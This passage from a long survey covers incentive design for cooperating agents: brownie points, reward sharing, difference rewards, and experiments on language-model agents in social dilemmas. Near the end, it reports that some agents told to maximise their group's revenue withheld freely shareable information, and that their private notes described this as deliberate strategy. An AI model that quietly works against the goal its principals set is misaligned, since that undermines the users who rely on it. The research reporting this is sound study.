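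The peak at 0.3 appeared only with 10 tasks per slot, the busiest schedule in these experiments. With fewer tasks, total income was about the same across a wide range of positive weights and apparently highest when agents ignored brownie points. Glass and Grosz thought few designers would want such agents, because they defaulted constantly and earned the team the least from its own work. Their view is reasonable if the team exists to keep computers running. But if social welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, the purely self-interested agents did best on the quieter schedules.

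The schedule affects whether leaving a task helps the team. Suppose an agent leaves a task worth 50 for an offer worth 120. If a colleague takes over and the search costs the team 12, the team's total rises by 108, because someone still earns the 50. If nobody can take over and the penalty is 90, the total falls by 20. The agent's brownie points change by the same amount in both cases, because the formula includes only the values of the task and the offer. Points therefore help the team when spare workers are scarce and mostly hinder it when there are plenty.

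Brownie points can also reduce the defaults caused by a known end date. When agents knew the team would break up after week 52, they had less and less future income to lose, and by the last week they defaulted nearly three times as often as agents with no known end date. Giving the points a high weight kept defaults lower.

### The team's rules and the agents' motives

How much conscience is useful also depends on how the team treats defaulters. *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) compared two policies in SPIRE with teams of 60. One was the ranking policy already described. The other assigned all tasks at random but reduced the pay for some of them according to the agent's record and, to a lesser extent, the whole team's.

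The pay cut starts small and grows steeply as defaults become more frequent. An agent's score each week is half its previous score plus about 1 for each default. An agent that defaults once a week eventually reaches a score of 2 and, by the paper's formula, still gets about 92% of its pay on the affected tasks, before the team's part of the reduction. With four defaults a week, the score reaches 8 and the agent gets only about 12%.

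Average income was highest with a brownie-point weight of 0.1 under the ranking policy, and with no brownie points under the pay-cut policy. Grosz and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because agents could predict their pay cuts fairly accurately, whereas an agent's future ranking depends on what 59 others do. If so, brownie points were partly making up for agents' poor forecasts of how much income they would lose by defaulting.

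The best weights were also low because the outside offers paid well. Team tasks were worth 5 to 100 and outside offers 100 to 195, so even the worst offer paid as much as the best task. At the standard settings for the ranking policy, a colleague was free to take over the task for about 95% of offers, so refusing every offer was very unlikely to maximize the agents' income. Grosz and colleagues report that the exact values made little difference to the nature of the results as long as offers paid more on average than tasks, but that condition makes defaulting worthwhile.

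The researchers also mixed agents that used brownie points with agents that didn't, under the ranking policy. In a mixed team, the agents without brownie points earned slightly more because they kept all the income from their outside work, while the whole team shared the cost of their defaults. But a team of only these agents earned less per member than a team in which everyone used brownie points, and every agent's income rose as more of its colleagues used them.

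The owners of these agents are therefore in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Grosz and colleagues thought the less responsible agents' advantage was too small to give designers much incentive to build them. That may hold for a few cooperating designers, but a self-interested owner would still take the small gain.

Charging a defaulting agent the full cost would remove this advantage. Grosz and colleagues expected such a charge to stop nearly all defaults and significantly reduce incomes. This is plausible because the agent already loses the pay for the task, which goes to its replacement, and good tasks in later weeks, which go to its colleagues. Neither is a loss to the team as a whole, so an agent that also had to pay the full cost would refuse offers that would benefit the team.

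Penalties can also discourage agents from joining. Grosz and colleagues cite experiments by Teague and Sonenberg in which agents could accept team tasks and later abandon them for better offers. Both brownie points and fines reduced defaults, but fines generally led to worse results for the group, because agents that expected a better offer didn't commit in the first place.

### Why the best weight varies

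Agents that learn by trial and error have a further difficulty with equal weights. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained groups of seven agents in two simulated worlds, using the same kind of reward sharing as before. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as agents pick more of a patch, and never if they take the last one. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. The agents started out selfish, and the researchers gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each one kept.

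| Share kept | Total reward in Commons Harvest | Total reward in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

With seven agents, an agent that gives its own reward a share of 1/7, or about 0.14, weights everyone's reward equally. The best average results came at shares of 0.29, where an agent counts its own reward about two and a half times as much as each other agent's, and 0.25, where it counts its own twice as much. Slightly lower shares were not significantly worse, so the evidence for an exact peak is weak. But in separate training runs that began without selfish habits, these intermediate shares again did better than equal weighting.

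Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent with an equal share of everyone's reward has trouble telling which rewards its own actions produced, and may become lazy because it is rewarded for the others' work. Keeping more of its own reward gives it a clearer signal. In a third environment, where selfish agents already benefited from cooperating in the long run, sharing slightly lowered the total reward.

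Errors in estimating other agents' payoffs have a similar effect. Suppose a fireboss estimates that one plan would save its neighbour 10 acres more than another. If such differences average zero and the errors are typically as large as the real differences, the best guess is that the plan would save only 5 acres more. A fireboss that wants the lowest total loss should then count the estimated 10 acres as 5. It would seem to give its neighbour's losses half weight, even though it weighs both agents' losses equally and is only allowing for error in its estimate. Hogg and Jennings used approximate estimates of this kind, so which weights work well in their simulation depends partly on how accurate the estimates were.

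Making better estimates takes time, and a fire grows while an agent calculates. Brownie points avoid this delay because an agent needs to know only what its task and the offer are worth. But with only that information, it can't distinguish a harmless default from a damaging one. A designer could improve on this with little extra calculation by reducing the points at stake when a colleague is free.

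Protecting an agent against selfish partners requires yet another weight. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent is certain to cooperate with its own kind only if its weight on itself is below 0.6. But it stops cooperating with a selfish partner, which always defects, only if that weight is above 0.8, so no fixed weight achieves both. At 0.75, an agent cooperates with its own kind only a quarter of the time, and it still cooperates with a selfish partner, getting nothing while the partner gets 5. An owner who wants both reliable cooperation and protection would need an agent that treats different partners differently, as Sen's reciprocating agents do.

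## Can each agent's reward be set so that pursuing it helps the group?

A designer who builds every agent can give each one any quantity to maximise, not just a balance between its own payoff and the others'. The agent can then pursue that quantity as single-mindedly as a selfish agent pursues its payoff.

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied large systems of reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They looked for a reward for each agent that would help the group when the agent pursued it. When the designer sets all the agents' goals, the agents have no private interests to lie about, so the designer doesn't need auctions or taxes that reward honesty.

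### Rewarding everyone with the total

The obvious choice is to reward every agent with the group's total result. If one agent changes its behaviour and the others don't, its reward rises exactly when the group's result rises. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward with this property "factored" or, more loosely, "aligned". Dividing the total among the agents doesn't guarantee alignment. In the example of ten jobs and two servers, the total time is the sum of the jobs' own times, yet agents that each minimise their own time still overload the second server.

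Agents learn slowly when each one's reward is the group's total. Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, and one is worth 1 more to the group than the other. A hundred other agents are also experimenting, and each one's contribution varies at random by about 1 from round to round. These variations partly cancel, but the total still varies by about 10. The agent would have to try each action about 800 times before the difference between its average rewards was twice the typical error. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a weak signal in a lot of noise.

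### The difference reward

Their solution was to subtract most of the noise. If G is the group's result, agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(with everyone's actions) − G(with agent i's action removed)

The second term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so if the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group's result. The reward is therefore aligned. In the example above, where the group's result is the sum of the contributions, the difference reward is the agent's own contribution, and the agent could see which action was better after trying each once.

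Wolpert and Tumer named this difference reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In the film, everyone else in the town has lived differently because he was never there. A difference reward is easier to work out because it holds the other agents' actions fixed, so nobody has to predict how they would have behaved in the agent's absence.

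*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also describes an "aristocrat utility", which compares an agent's action with its average action instead of with the agent's absence. This utility is easier to learn from but harder to calculate.

### The bar experiment

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on a version of Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Every week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group. This value peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and is close to zero when the bar is packed. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2. An even split of 24 agents per night is worth only 3.1.

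The agents used a simple learning method. Each kept an estimate of its reward for every night, adjusted the estimate after each visit, and increasingly chose the nights with high estimates. The table shows the results for three kinds of reward, both when all seven nights counted equally and when only one counted.

| Reward for each agent | All nights count | One night counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of its night's value | Poor, and worse as agents learn | Poor, and worse as agents learn |
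| The group's total | Best result after 6,500 weeks | Best result after 1,250 weeks |
| Difference reward | Best result, over 30 times sooner | Best result, 5 times sooner |

On a night with x visitors, each agent's equal share of the night's value is e^(−x/6), which is highest on the emptiest night. When all nights count, agents that maximise their shares therefore have only one equilibrium, the even split. Difference rewards discourage that split. With 24 visitors every night, each agent's difference reward is about −0.058, because the group would be better off if that agent stayed at home. Agents have to go out, but one that moved to another night would receive about −0.052, because an extra visitor lowers the value of a more crowded night by less. Agents therefore gain by crowding onto one night and leaving the others emptier.

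The difference reward also took less information to calculate than the group's total, because an agent needed to know only how many others came on its own night rather than the attendance for the whole week.

### Five jobs on the second server

In the ten-job example, k jobs on the second server take k minutes each, or k² minutes in total. Without one of them, the others would take (k − 1)² minutes in total, so each job there adds 2k − 1 minutes, k for itself and 1 for each of the k − 1 jobs it delays. A job on the first server always adds 10 minutes. An agent's difference reward is the negative of the number of minutes its job adds.

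| Jobs on the second server | Each job's own time | Delay it causes others | Minutes it adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

With difference rewards, a fifth job joins the second server because 9 is less than 10, but a sixth does not because 11 is more than 10. If the second server already has nine or ten jobs, they leave one at a time until five remain, which is the best arrangement.

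Charging agents for the delays they cause gives the same answer. Suppose each agent is still self-interested but must pay for every minute it delays someone else. A job on the second server then takes k minutes and incurs a charge worth k − 1 minutes, for a total of 2k − 1 again. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) accordingly treats tolls as a special case of giving agents new goals.

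The two methods lead agents to the same choices but affect their owners differently. With charges, the five jobs on the second server each cost 9 minutes' worth and the other five cost 10. Compared with having nine jobs on the second server, four owners are a minute worse off and nobody is better off. The gain goes to whoever collects the charges, which total 20 minutes' worth. Refunding a fixed 2 minutes' worth to every owner would lower the costs to 7 and 8, leaving all ten better off than with nine jobs on the second server. A designed reward needs no refund because it is only a number inside a program.

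The Shapley value is another way of giving credit, which looks fairer but fails in this example. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's result, taken over every order in which the agents could arrive. Garrido-Merchán gives a case in which an agent's difference reward is 10 and its Shapley value is 6.67. Shapley values always add up to the group's result, which difference rewards generally don't. When five jobs share the second server, each adds 9 minutes by the difference calculation, or 45 in all, though together they take only 25. In order of arrival, they add 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 minutes, so each job's Shapley value is 5 minutes and the five values add up to 25.

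But each job's own time is also 5 minutes, and a job's Shapley share equals its own time for any number of jobs. Agents rewarded by Shapley value would therefore behave exactly like selfish ones and put nine or ten jobs on the second server. A rule that divides the group's result exactly can still give the agents bad incentives.

### Learners with rewards of their own

Reinforcement learners readily fall into social dilemmas when each has only its own reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which cooperation takes many steps instead of a single move. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, and either can remove the other for a while by hitting it twice with a beam, which earns no reward. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce, they learned to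 shoot often, since a lone agent can take every apple.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey and get a larger reward if both are nearby when it is caught. Agents with larger neural networks cooperated more in this game but less in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a rival in Gathering is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together in Wolfpack is harder to learn than hunting alone. Agents with larger networks therefore got better at the harder behaviour in each game, whether or not it helped the group.

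Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. This is compatible with the folk theorem, by which patience makes cooperation easier to sustain, because the theorem is about agents whose strategies respond to defection. These learners treated each other as part of the environment. For a patient learner in Gathering, removing a rival was worthwhile because it could collect more apples later.

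Researchers often responded by adding the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) warn in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that a car trained only for the social good might wait at a crossroads indefinitely if this lowered the average journey time. In their experiments, fully social agents sometimes let one agent collect all the rewards. Partly selfish agents did not make such sacrifices, and in some cases the group's total reward was also higher.

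They also trained the selfish and social parts of an agent's judgement separately and combined them only when it chose an action. This let them train the social part with methods designed to identify each agent's contribution. One such method, COMA, compares an agent's action with the average of its alternatives while the other agents' actions stay fixed, much as the aristocrat utility does.

### Work from 2026

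According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), agents that learn independently often end up in mutual defection unless someone modifies their rewards or incentives.

Newer experiments also show the weakness of rewarding each agent with the group's total. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) used a simulated economy in which companies can spend their own capital to reduce climate risk for all companies. Agents trained on everyone's summed rewards found the best policies with two companies and two investors, but not in larger groups. Duque and colleagues suspect that the agents in larger groups could not separate the effects of their own actions from those of others.

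Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes how agents learn instead of what they are rewarded for. It pushes an agent towards actions that also help the others when the agent has recently done better than it predicted, and away from them when it has done worse. The method still found good policies with up to ten agents. But the economy became a social dilemma only after Duque and colleagues made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective as in the original simulation. At the original setting, selfish and climate-conscious investors ended up about equally rich.

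Methods that add others' rewards also assume that an agent can see those rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this assumption. Its agents learn to predict their own rewards, watch what happens to the others, and estimate what they would have received in the others' place. The best of these agents earned more in total than selfish learners in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the two worlds in which Willis and colleagues tested reward sharing, and in a third called Escape Room.

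In Escape Room and Clean Up, they did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned a higher total, but nearly all the extra went to one of them. The main experiments suited the method because every agent got the same reward for the same event. If rewards differed, an agent rewarded for apples would misjudge the rewards of one that wasn't.

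Comparing agents' rewards can do harm when their circumstances differ. Some designers penalise an agent for earning more or less than the others, hoping that equality will encourage cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which an earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence the second prisoner could receive.

| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
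|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | 1 year, 6 years | 3 years, 5 years |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0 years, 8 years | 2 years, 7 years |

Suppose two prisoners receive sentences that differ by five years if both cooperate. If only the second defects, the difference falls to two years, so a penalty for inequality rewards the defection. Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent's result on a scale from 0 for its own worst outcome to 1 for its own best. Both prisoners then score 0.67 if they cooperate, while if only one defects, the defector scores 1 and the other scores 0. In their experiments with unequal agents, cooperation emerged faster with this adjustment.

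Work on assigning credit has moved closer to Wolpert and Tumer's idea. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) argues that a shared reward can't separate the contributions of agents that use software tools together. Its training method supplements the shared reward with one for each agent's marginal contribution and another for using the tools properly. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) has a language model write the reward programs for cooperating learners, and treats how each program divides credit among them as something to measure and revise.

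### What the designer must control and know

Difference rewards work only if the designer controls every agent. They don't protect individual agents from losses, such as those of the 132 agents in the packed bar. If the ten jobs had separate owners, the owners of the jobs left on the first server would gain by installing agents that minimise their own job's time.

The designer also has to know the group's objective. Shilov and colleagues point out that if designers tune agents' utilities or tolls to lower the price of anarchy, the "optimal" design can depend on the arbitrary units of the agents' payoffs. Difference rewards have the same weakness, because rescaling one agent's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total, as it did for the satellite's owners. Some objectives are hard to learn from. If the group's result is the payoff of its worst-off member, most agents' actions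 don't affect it, so those agents can't learn from their difference rewards which actions are better.

Finally, someone has to estimate what the result would be without each agent. This was easy in the bar but is harder in a network, where a packet adds to the load at every router it passes through and may slow later traffic. Wolpert and Tumer used a rough estimate in their routing experiments. Each router compared the network's total cost with what the cost would be if all the traffic for a given destination disappeared. They tested this on a network like the one Braess discovered, in which adding a link can make every trip slower.

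| Average cost per packet, with four units of traffic | Without the extra link | With the extra link |
|---|---|---|
| Routers that minimise their own packets' costs | 72.00 | 87.37 |
| Routers with estimated difference rewards | 72.25 | 73.41 |

The extra link raised costs by 21% for the selfish routers and by less than 2% for the routers with difference rewards, even though the selfish routers had perfect information about current costs. However, about half the time, a calculation using full knowledge of the network's loads replaced the choice made by a difference-reward router. Without this help, the difference-reward routers did about as well as the selfish ones on this network and worse on a larger one. The experiment is good evidence for the choice of reward, but weaker evidence that simple learners can maximise it unaided.

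### Rational learners and Pareto optimal results

Even perfectly calculated difference rewards can leave a group at a suboptimal equilibrium. In the best plan game, both agents get 7 if both choose A and 6 if both choose B. If one agent chooses B, the other's difference reward is 2 higher for B than for A, so once both choose B, neither gains by switching alone. The agents also need a way to coordinate on A.

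Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, built this requirement into a definition of social intelligence for two agents that play a game repeatedly. The agents keep their own payoffs and may come from different designers. Each must meet two conditions:

- **Individual rationality.** Whatever its partner does, the agent ends up with little regret. One measure of regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, if its partner's moves had stayed the same.
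- **Compatibility.** When two such agents meet, their average payoffs are close to those of a Pareto optimal equilibrium, or better for at least one of them.

Loftin and colleagues proved that such agents can exist. Their agents begin by following an agreed convention, such as "both choose A" in the best plan game. If an agent's regret grows too large, it switches to a learning rule that keeps regret low against any partner.

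This addresses the coordination problem, but not the prisoner's dilemma. Loftin and colleagues compare an outcome only with other equilibria of a single round. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so it counts as Pareto optimal under their definition, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Their condition on regret also rules out steady cooperation. Two agents that always cooperate each get 3 per round, but each would have got 5 by defecting if the other's moves had stayed the same, so each has a regret of 2 per round. This calculation leaves out the retaliation that makes cooperation worthwhile in repeated games.

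The agents also need to share a convention beforehand. Loftin and colleagues point out that a group could use an arbitrary opening sequence of moves as a password and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong. They leave open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with every socially intelligent group.

Someone who designs all the agents could use difference rewards to make the best outcome an equilibrium and a convention to select it. Separate owners could adopt a convention without changing their agents' rewards, but in a prisoner's dilemma the only convention that meets Loftin and colleagues' conditions is for both agents to defect.

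## Do agents built on language models show the same conflict?

Nearly every agent described so far had a payoff or reward that somebody wrote down as a number. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) has no such number. The model's developer trains it to continue text, most of it written by people, and then to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. The agent's choices depend on that training and on the prompt, the written instructions for the task.

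These agents also act for different users. A developer could train all copies of a model to weigh one another's interests, but the developer doesn't control how each user instructs a copy or which other companies' models that copy will meet.

Researchers can describe a prisoner's dilemma to an agent built on a language model, but the points in the description are a payoff only if the agent treats them as one. An agent that defects may be pursuing points for itself, following an instruction to pursue them, or repeating what people usually write about prisoner's dilemmas.

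### Reasoning and free-riding

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, might find the selfish solution more often. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having groups of seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of the public goods game. Each agent got 20 tokens a round, and contributions to a pool were multiplied by 1.6, then shared equally among its members.

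Agents first chose between two pools. In one, they could spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from the recipient. The other pool had no rewards or punishments. Including the extra tokens, each agent would get 52 a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed anything. The prompt gave the rules but no goal.

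| Model | Average contribution | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
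| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four are conventional models and the rest are reasoning models. Only the two o1 models free-rode most of the time. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave about ten tokens each round, regardless of what the others did. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run.

At medium effort, o3-mini's contributions should have raised the average payoff from 40 to 46.6, but the agents got only 41.5 because punishments used up most of the gain. A punishment destroys four tokens, while a reward only moves a token between agents.

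The agents also explained their choices. In one example, o1-mini correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because its pool had no sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". With seven agents in a pool, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token, so this is wrong unless rewards from the others make up the difference. Llama mentioned such rewards, but its choice may have resulted as much from bad arithmetic as from concern for the group.

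### Newer models

Some newer models still free-ride, but whether a model reasons no longer reliably predicts whether it will. In the study described earlier, Tewolde and colleagues also ran their four dilemmas once without repetition or contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B nearly always defected, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with its reasoning on or off. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the models that defected were also following instructions.

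Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in games of ten rounds. The models played coordination games similarly, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Reasoning made little difference within a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, and the two rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point.

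Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable, because nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per combination, while the small ones also played one another. Claude's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more often than its small ones, but the difference in opponents may explain part of that gap.

The prompts included the number of rounds, so a selfish agent had nothing to lose by defecting in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than half the time up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

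Many current models also respond to their partner's behavior. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), cooperation by Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones.

These rates depend more on an experiment's wording, partners and payoffs than on any fixed disposition of the model. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, and it cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026). But in Affonso's tests, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner had defected.

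### Paying to avert a disaster

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for cooperation that was in no one's interest. In their game, six agents start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

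An equal share of the target is 20, so a group that just reaches the target keeps 20 per agent. A group that pays nothing keeps 40(1 − p) per agent on average. Paying is therefore better for the group when p is above 1/2 and worse when it is below.

In groups of six copies of the same model, four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 usually paid much more. The table shows the average amount each agent paid at zero risk and its expected payoff averaged over eleven risk levels from 0 to 1.

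| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told only its own cash matters | Average payoff over all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 5.0 |

At zero risk, paying costs the agent something and helps nobody, so neither self-interest nor concern for others can explain it. Huynh and colleagues found that removing words such as "disaster" from the prompt made little difference, while stating a selfish goal made a large difference for three of the four models that had been paying.

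But even with this goal, most of them didn't adjust their payments much to the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20 when the risk was only 10%. A very cautious agent might also pay that much, since a catastrophe would leave it with nothing. Only GPT-5.6 Luna changed its payments substantially, from about 8 at a 10% risk to 20 at 90%.

The best possible payoff, averaged over all risk levels, is 25.5. A group that never paid anything would average 20, and none of the five models beat that. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid an equal share, and its losses at low risk cancelled its gains at high risk. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the members of its groups nearly always paid 18 each and still missed the target. Grok 4.20 kept paying after the pool was full.

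In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Three of the five models mostly answered correctly for each level of risk, but they still paid the same amount at every level.

The models did no better with scripted partners. In 1,000 games with five partners that followed a fixed rule, a model made the best possible reply in only 186, and in all of those the best reply was an equal share. With partners that never contributed, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each put in 11 or 12 units after the target had become impossible to reach.

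Mixing models created new failures. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but groups of five Flash-Lite agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen3-235B agent usually skipped the last payment, and the others had paid exactly their shares. A group that overpaid could still reach the target despite a missed payment. Adding one Grok 4.20 agent, which overpaid, to five Qwen3-235B agents was enough for the group to reach the target in most games.

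### Self-interest, habit or obedience?

An explicit goal in the prompt strongly affects how agents behave. It stopped most of the pointless payments in the disaster game and may explain the defections that Tewolde and colleagues observed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gave agents different objectives, and sellers with a preference for efficiency often traded at a loss.

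But agents told to help their group sometimes fail to do so even when they would lose nothing by helping, so obedience is not the whole explanation. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, instructed groups of ten agents to maximise their total revenue. Agents earned revenue by completing tasks that needed pieces of information, many of which other agents held. They lost nothing by asking for a piece or sending one, and the sender kept a copy. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and always sent, and groups of o3-mini agents completed 50% as many. Groups of agents using o3, a more capable model, completed 17% as many.

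Yadav and colleagues then automated each half of the exchange in turn. When the system answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all completed more than 90% of the best total, so they could make requests and finish tasks. When the system made every request and the agents answered, the same three models completed less than 20%.

The researchers conclude that these models withheld information, and agents' private notes in the weaker groups often described this as a deliberate strategy. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and did much worse once the requests were automatic, so it may simply have struggled with the number of requests.

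Sending information was free, so a self-interested agent had no reason to either withhold it or send it. Small payments for sending information got the withholding models to cooperate, which suggests that those agents gave some weight to their own revenue despite their instructions.

Imitation of people explains less of the models' behavior than one might expect. In the original disaster experiment, human groups reached the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%, whereas most of the models paid the same at both. People in the original version of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. The models might instead be repeating what people write about fairness, but Affonso found large differences between companies, even though their models learn from much the same text. Those differences point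 to later training. Huynh and colleagues also suggest that later training may teach models to pay their share unless told otherwise. They present this as a hypothesis because their data show what the models chose but not why.

Most plausibly, training gives a model a default behavior that a clear goal often overrides, and how well the model then pursues the goal varies widely. Gemini 3 Pro's defections in the last round look calculated. Grok 4.20's contributions to a pool that was already full don't fit any of the three explanations.

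How much an agent values another's payoff can also depend on who the other agent is. According to *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT Sol 5.6 valued another agent's credits as highly as its own if the prompt described that agent as a copy or continuation of itself, or as having similar goals. Otherwise, it valued them less. However, the model became much less willing to give anything up under repeated evaluation.

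Agents might treat copies differently for reasons other than concern for their own kind. Durfee had described how a perfectly selfish agent would cooperate if it assumed that the others would act as it did. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told agents how similar they were to their partners. In the public goods game, Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60%, while Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

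Reasoning about copies can also go wrong when agents need to act differently from one another. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes a task in which a group does best if a third of its members take part, and its loss is the square of the distance from that share. When nothing distinguished the agents, Claude Sonnet 5 (with reasoning on) and two Gemini models never took part. Gemini's summaries often included the argument that identical agents would all choose alike, and that having nobody take part (a loss of 1/9) was better than having everybody (a loss of 4/9). If each agent had taken part with a probability of one-third, any group of three or more would have had an expected loss below 1/9. When each agent had a private identifying number, the Gemini models and GPT-6 Sol mostly solved the problem by taking part only if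 their number was in the lowest third of its range.

### Seeing what the others do

Reciprocity and reputation require agents to know how others have behaved, so more information might improve cooperation. Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, using ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in six games of 20 rounds. They varied the number of links between agents from 0 to 90, and each link let one agent see another's past actions.

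More links helped, or did no harm, in three games where the choices that attract an individual also benefit the group. In one, agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target. In another, they search among unknown options, and in the third, they gain from a hunt only if all of them join. More links lowered welfare in a version of the El Farol bar problem and in two public goods games, one of which had a threshold.

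In the ordinary public goods game, the group did best with no links, because agents that saw low contributions tended to copy them. In the threshold game, seeing others' contributions could spread free-riding but could also help agents reach the threshold together. Total welfare in this game fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 as the number of links approached 70, and dropped to 2,793 with all 90.

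The arrangement of the links also mattered, mainly in the three games where information did harm. With 40 links, the worst layout was two tight clusters joined by a bridge. The agents in each cluster settled into their own bad habits, and welfare was 13% to 33% lower than in the best layout.

This result comes from one small model and only six games. Even when three games all rank below the other three, the usual test can't give a p-value lower than 0.05, the value Ilami and Heydari report. Evidence from other models is mixed. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 87% with no remembered history to 25% with 80 remembered rounds, while three other models stayed at or near 100%. Tewolde and colleagues found that a longer record of partners' actions made reputation less effective, and that models using reputation cooperated less with a partner that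 had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

### Which agents would spread?

If users switch to the models used by whoever earns the most, the mix of agents will change even if no agent learns anything. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from mixed groups to estimate how the mix would change in their disaster game.

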